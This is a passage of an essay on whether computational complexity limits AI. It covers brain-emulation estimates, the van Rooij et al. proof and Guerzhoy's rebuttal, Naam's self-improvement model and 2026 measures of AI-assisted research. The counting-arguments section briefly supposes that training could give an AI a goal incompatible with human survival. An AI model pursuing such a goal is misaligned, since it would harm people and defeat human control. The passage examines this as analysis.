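In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) agrees that superintelligent programs are far too rare to find by brute force. But he argues that their rarity would rule out finding one only if the library of possible programs had no structure, in which case nobody could write useful programs at all. He compares this reasoning to William Dembski's argument that Darwinian evolution is impossible, which also assumes a search space without structure.

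The greeting program's message has 13 characters, and replacing any one of them with another letter gives a program that still runs. Many programs that differ slightly from a working program therefore work too, and this structure lets a programmer improve a program step by step, as in Dawkins's weasel program. Programmers can also make what Häggström calls "clever macro-moves", such as joining two working programs, which blind mutation would almost never produce. He expected superintelligence by the end of the century and perhaps much sooner.

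Husfeldt and Häggström also disagreed about copying a brain into a computer. Bostrom had written that once technicians can automatically simulate small pieces of brain tissue, the rest is a matter of scaling. Husfeldt replied that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström saw no reason for the work to grow exponentially, since copying a brain twice as large should take roughly twice as long.

In the comments below Häggström's post, Husfeldt said that he wasn't claiming exponential growth. He roughly estimated that simulating one brain would take 100 billion computers, assuming that the work grows with the square of the number of neurons. Another commenter objected that a neuron connects to only about a thousand others, and Husfeldt agreed that he had no particular reason for the square. With 10<sup>14</sup> connections, each updated 100 times a second, the simulation needs 10<sup>16</sup> operations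 a second, or ten million of Husfeldt's computers. Today's fastest supercomputers perform more than 10<sup>18</sup>. The lower estimate assumes that neurons are simple and that somebody has mapped all the connections, but Husfeldt pointed out that nobody knew how to describe what a neuron does.

### Was evolution just lucky?

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* questions whether evolution's success shows that the search is feasible. It conjectures that designing a general intelligence takes exponentially long. Evolution would then almost always fail, but in an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere. Observers would exist only where it succeeded, so we would find ourselves on such a planet however small the odds were.

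The post divides intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by luck, perhaps in a chimp-like ancestor. It concludes that engineers can't design the hard part and must copy it from the brain. One reader objected that the same reasoning should rule out programs that play chess or recognise objects. The author replied that those programs are narrow, whereas people solve an enormous variety of problems.

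The selection effect is real and weakens any argument from evolution alone. But the post makes a prediction that has held up poorly. By 2026 general-purpose AI models were designing proteins, writing software and proving theorems, and nobody had built them by copying a brain. The post's author could answer that the models learned from human writing and so got the hard part from us indirectly. That is possible, but it would mean a program can extract the hard part from text, which is far easier than reverse-engineering a brain.

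### How machine learning searches

The models of 2026 came from machine learning, the approach Husfeldt doubted. In November 2026, internal Anthropic models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was one of his sample requests for Einstein's program.

A neural network is a program with a fixed structure and a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. If it has a billion weights of 16 bits each, there are 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4,800,000,000</sup>, possible settings. Training a language model starts from random weights. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the training program measures how far off the prediction was. The program then works backwards through the calculation to find how a slight increase in each weight would change the error. This takes only a few times as much computation as the prediction, whereas testing the weights one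 at a time would take a billion further predictions. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to more text.

Engineers repeat this an enormous number of times. Each step provides feedback on a billion choices at once, so engineers have found the kind of gradient that Husfeldt thought nobody could follow. It leads towards better prediction, and nobody knew in advance that better prediction would bring so many other abilities.

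Training is nevertheless NP-hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two hidden units (artificial neurons between the input and the output) and one output unit. Deciding whether any weights make this network classify every example in a given set correctly is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. But engineers don't need a perfect fit to every conceivable set of examples. They also use networks much larger than they need to be, so a great many settings of the weights work well, just as many random proteins could attach to ATP.

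The data must also have patterns that such a search can find. MIT's Poggio Lab offers two principles to explain this. The first is that the functions worth learning are built from simple parts, which follows if a computer must be able to evaluate them efficiently. This principle can't be enough by itself, since a computer can also evaluate a cipher efficiently, and no known method learns to predict a good cipher's output without the key. The second principle, about the geometry of the learning problem, is meant to explain why simple training methods can find good solutions.

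### A claimed proof that learning can't succeed

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that machine learning cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build such a mind from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it.

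Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. If ten of a thousand possible replies are human-like, this rate is 1 per cent. Ingenia's program needs to beat it by only a small margin ε(n). Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for every fixed d.

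Van Rooij and colleagues make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in several other ways. Her examples contain no errors and are an unbiased sample of human behaviour. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is certain to exist, and it may run in polynomial time. They argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real one must be at least as hard.

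The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program below a given length predicts every label correctly.
2. No program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The solver has to say which of the two cases holds. A cipher shows why they may be hard to tell apart. If each label is one bit of the string's encryption under a secret key, a short program that contains the key predicts every label, but the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

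Now suppose that Ingenia has a polynomial-time method for her own task. Someone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours:

1. Run Ingenia's method on the examples to get a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if it clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

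In the first case, a good program exists, so Ingenia's method will almost certainly find one that beats chance within a reasonable number of runs. In the second case, there is nothing to find. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable problem in polynomial time, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. (The result still depends on a conjecture. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that hardness results for learning any reasonable class of functions need an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.)

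They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. Ingenia's task is to learn from human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, her method has to work on whatever examples that problem supplies, including encrypted ones. The theorem therefore covers only methods that can learn from every source of examples a computer could efficiently generate. A method that works on human behaviour but fails on ciphers would not contradict it.

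Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. The proof does not depend on the examples coming from people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" and conclude that no program can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures, although programs have done this well since 2012. One could even conclude that no program can learn to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

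He compares the mistake to calling a particular guest-list puzzle intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, even though the puzzle is easy to solve if every condition in it names only two people.

According to Guerzhoy, the paper and its first author both consider it significant that the proof allows only sources that a computer can sample in polynomial time. This excludes some sources, but he answers that it still allows many that look nothing like human behaviour, such as strings that break every rule of grammar. Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. It would also require accounting for learning methods' built-in preferences for certain patterns, which may happen to suit human behaviour.

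A defender could reply that human behaviour includes ciphers, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and notes that learning may become easy if the data include the written working. Without the working, some cases are trivially impossible, such as predicting a message encrypted with a secret one-time pad. But other people can't predict that message either, so a machine that failed to would be no less human-like.

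Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that existing AI already seems human-like. They reply that it seems so only in lenient tests, and that rigorous ones expose the difference. AI models do differ from people in many ways, but the theorem rules out much more than close resemblance. It implies that no feasible method can do even slightly better than chance as situations get more complex. If a phone's keyboard can suggest 50,000 words, and 50 of them would sound natural at a certain point in a message, a random suggestion would sound natural one time in a thousand. Even old phones did far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could still reply that their result is about what happens as situations grow, so success at today's sizes proves little. But then the result doesn't imply failure at the sizes that matter either, because human conversations and lives have limited length.

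Guerzhoy shows that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is easy to learn, but he doesn't claim that it is.

### Counting arguments

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges classes the theorem as a counting argument. People who make such arguments start with the number of possible states of something, observe that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that nobody could ever find one that does. Creationists argue this way about proteins. Gyges answers that working things tend to resemble other working things. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution could make one by slightly altering the other.

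According to Gyges, van Rooij and colleagues argue that even a 15-minute conversation has about 10<sup>270</sup> possible situations, too many for any learning system to handle. Gyges replies that nearly all of these are nonsense that would never come up, and that the rest resemble one another.

The theorem follows from a reduction, not a count, so this isn't quite fair to it. A large search space alone does not make a problem NP-hard, as sorting shows. But the theorem and the counting arguments fail for a similar reason, which is that both ignore the structure of the cases that arise. The counting arguments weigh every possibility equally, and the theorem requires success on every source of examples.

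Gyges makes the same criticism of some people who fear AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, has argued that the space of possible minds is so large that it contains minds with almost any goal. Gyges thinks Yudkowsky and his colleagues then treat a new AI as if it were a random draw from this space, which would almost certainly have a goal incompatible with human survival. But engineers train AIs on human data and build on earlier systems rather than drawing minds at random.

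The reply works against arguments that rely only on the number of harmful goals. It does not show that training produces good goals, because training could favour a harmful goal for other reasons.

### Naam's 70 per cent

Even if people can build a mind more intelligent than themselves, that mind may struggle to build one more intelligent still. Ramez Naam made this argument against runaway self-improvement, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

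The figure comes from a simple model in which the human team has an ability of 1 and does one unit of design work a year. Designing a mind of ability I takes I² units. An AI of ability 2 does two units of work a year, so in one year it can design a mind of ability √2, or about 1.41, which is 71 per cent of the AI's own ability.

But this gives the AI much less time than its makers had. By the same rule, a mind of ability 2 takes four units of work, so the team needed four years to design it. In four years, the AI would do eight units of work and could design a mind of ability √8, or about 2.83, 41 per cent above its own. In a later post, Naam used a model in which a mind of ability 1 can create one of ability 2, so he too seems to have dropped the stricter assumption.

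The table shows how the result depends on the exponent. In each row, the team has an ability of 1 and the first AI has an ability of 2.

| Work needed to design a mind of ability I | What the first AI designs in one year | What it designs in the time its makers took | Limit if every generation takes that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 2 | 4 | None |
| I<sup>1.5</sup> | 1.59 | 3.17 | 8 |
| I² | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4 |
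| I³ | 1.26 | 2.52 | 2.83 |

With an exponent of 2, the generations after the first AI have abilities of 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones approach 4. A mind with an ability of 4 does 16 units of work in four years, which is just enough to design its equal. Naam is therefore right that progress in this model levels off for any exponent above 1, but wrong to imply, with his figure of 70 per cent, that it goes backwards.

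Branwen replies that an AI could always copy itself, so its successor never has to be less able. His more important objection is that the model holds computing power fixed. With an exponent of 2, an AI of ability I needs 4I² units of work to design a mind twice as able, and does I units a year, so the job takes 4I years. The human team therefore takes four years, the first AI eight and the second 16. If copies of an AI can share the work without loss, doubling the number of computers in each generation keeps every step at four years.

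A million times the computing power then allows about 20 more doublings of ability. With an exponent of 3, each doubling requires four times the computers, so the same increase allows about ten doublings. If the work instead doubled with every added unit of ability, a million times the computing power would add only a little over 20 units. Whether added resources can keep self-improvement going depends on how steeply the difficulty grows. Nobody has measured this growth or agreed on a unit of ability.

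Branwen also points out that self-improvement could matter without continuing forever, because it could stop far above the human level. Brains seem to show diminishing returns too. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and Branwen doubts that people are that much smarter in absolute terms, yet people have remade the planet and driven many other species extinct.

### AI research by AI in 2026

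By 2026 researchers could begin to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not significantly accelerated, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

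One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it takes up 30 per cent of a research project, and the rest is spent running experiments and deciding what to try next. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would still leave 70 per cent of the work, so the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. AI could also be helping even though the trend is steady, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Naam assumed.

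In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report carries more weight because it is based on measurements, but he may have been describing newer work. Both could also be true if AI contributes much to progress that would otherwise have slowed.

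Choosing experiments is closer to the argument about search, because a good choice saves many failed tries. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, and the same separate coding agent ran them throughout. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments.

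That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the December models were only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. For a lab limited mainly by computing power for experiments, a gain like this would be almost as useful as buying more computers. But eight tasks are a small sample, and real research programmes last longer and have less clearly defined goals.

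The doubling can't continue forever, since even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments to learn how a new design behaves. Nobody has calculated the minimum number of experiments, unlike the 226 comparisons needed to sort a pack of cards, so nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.
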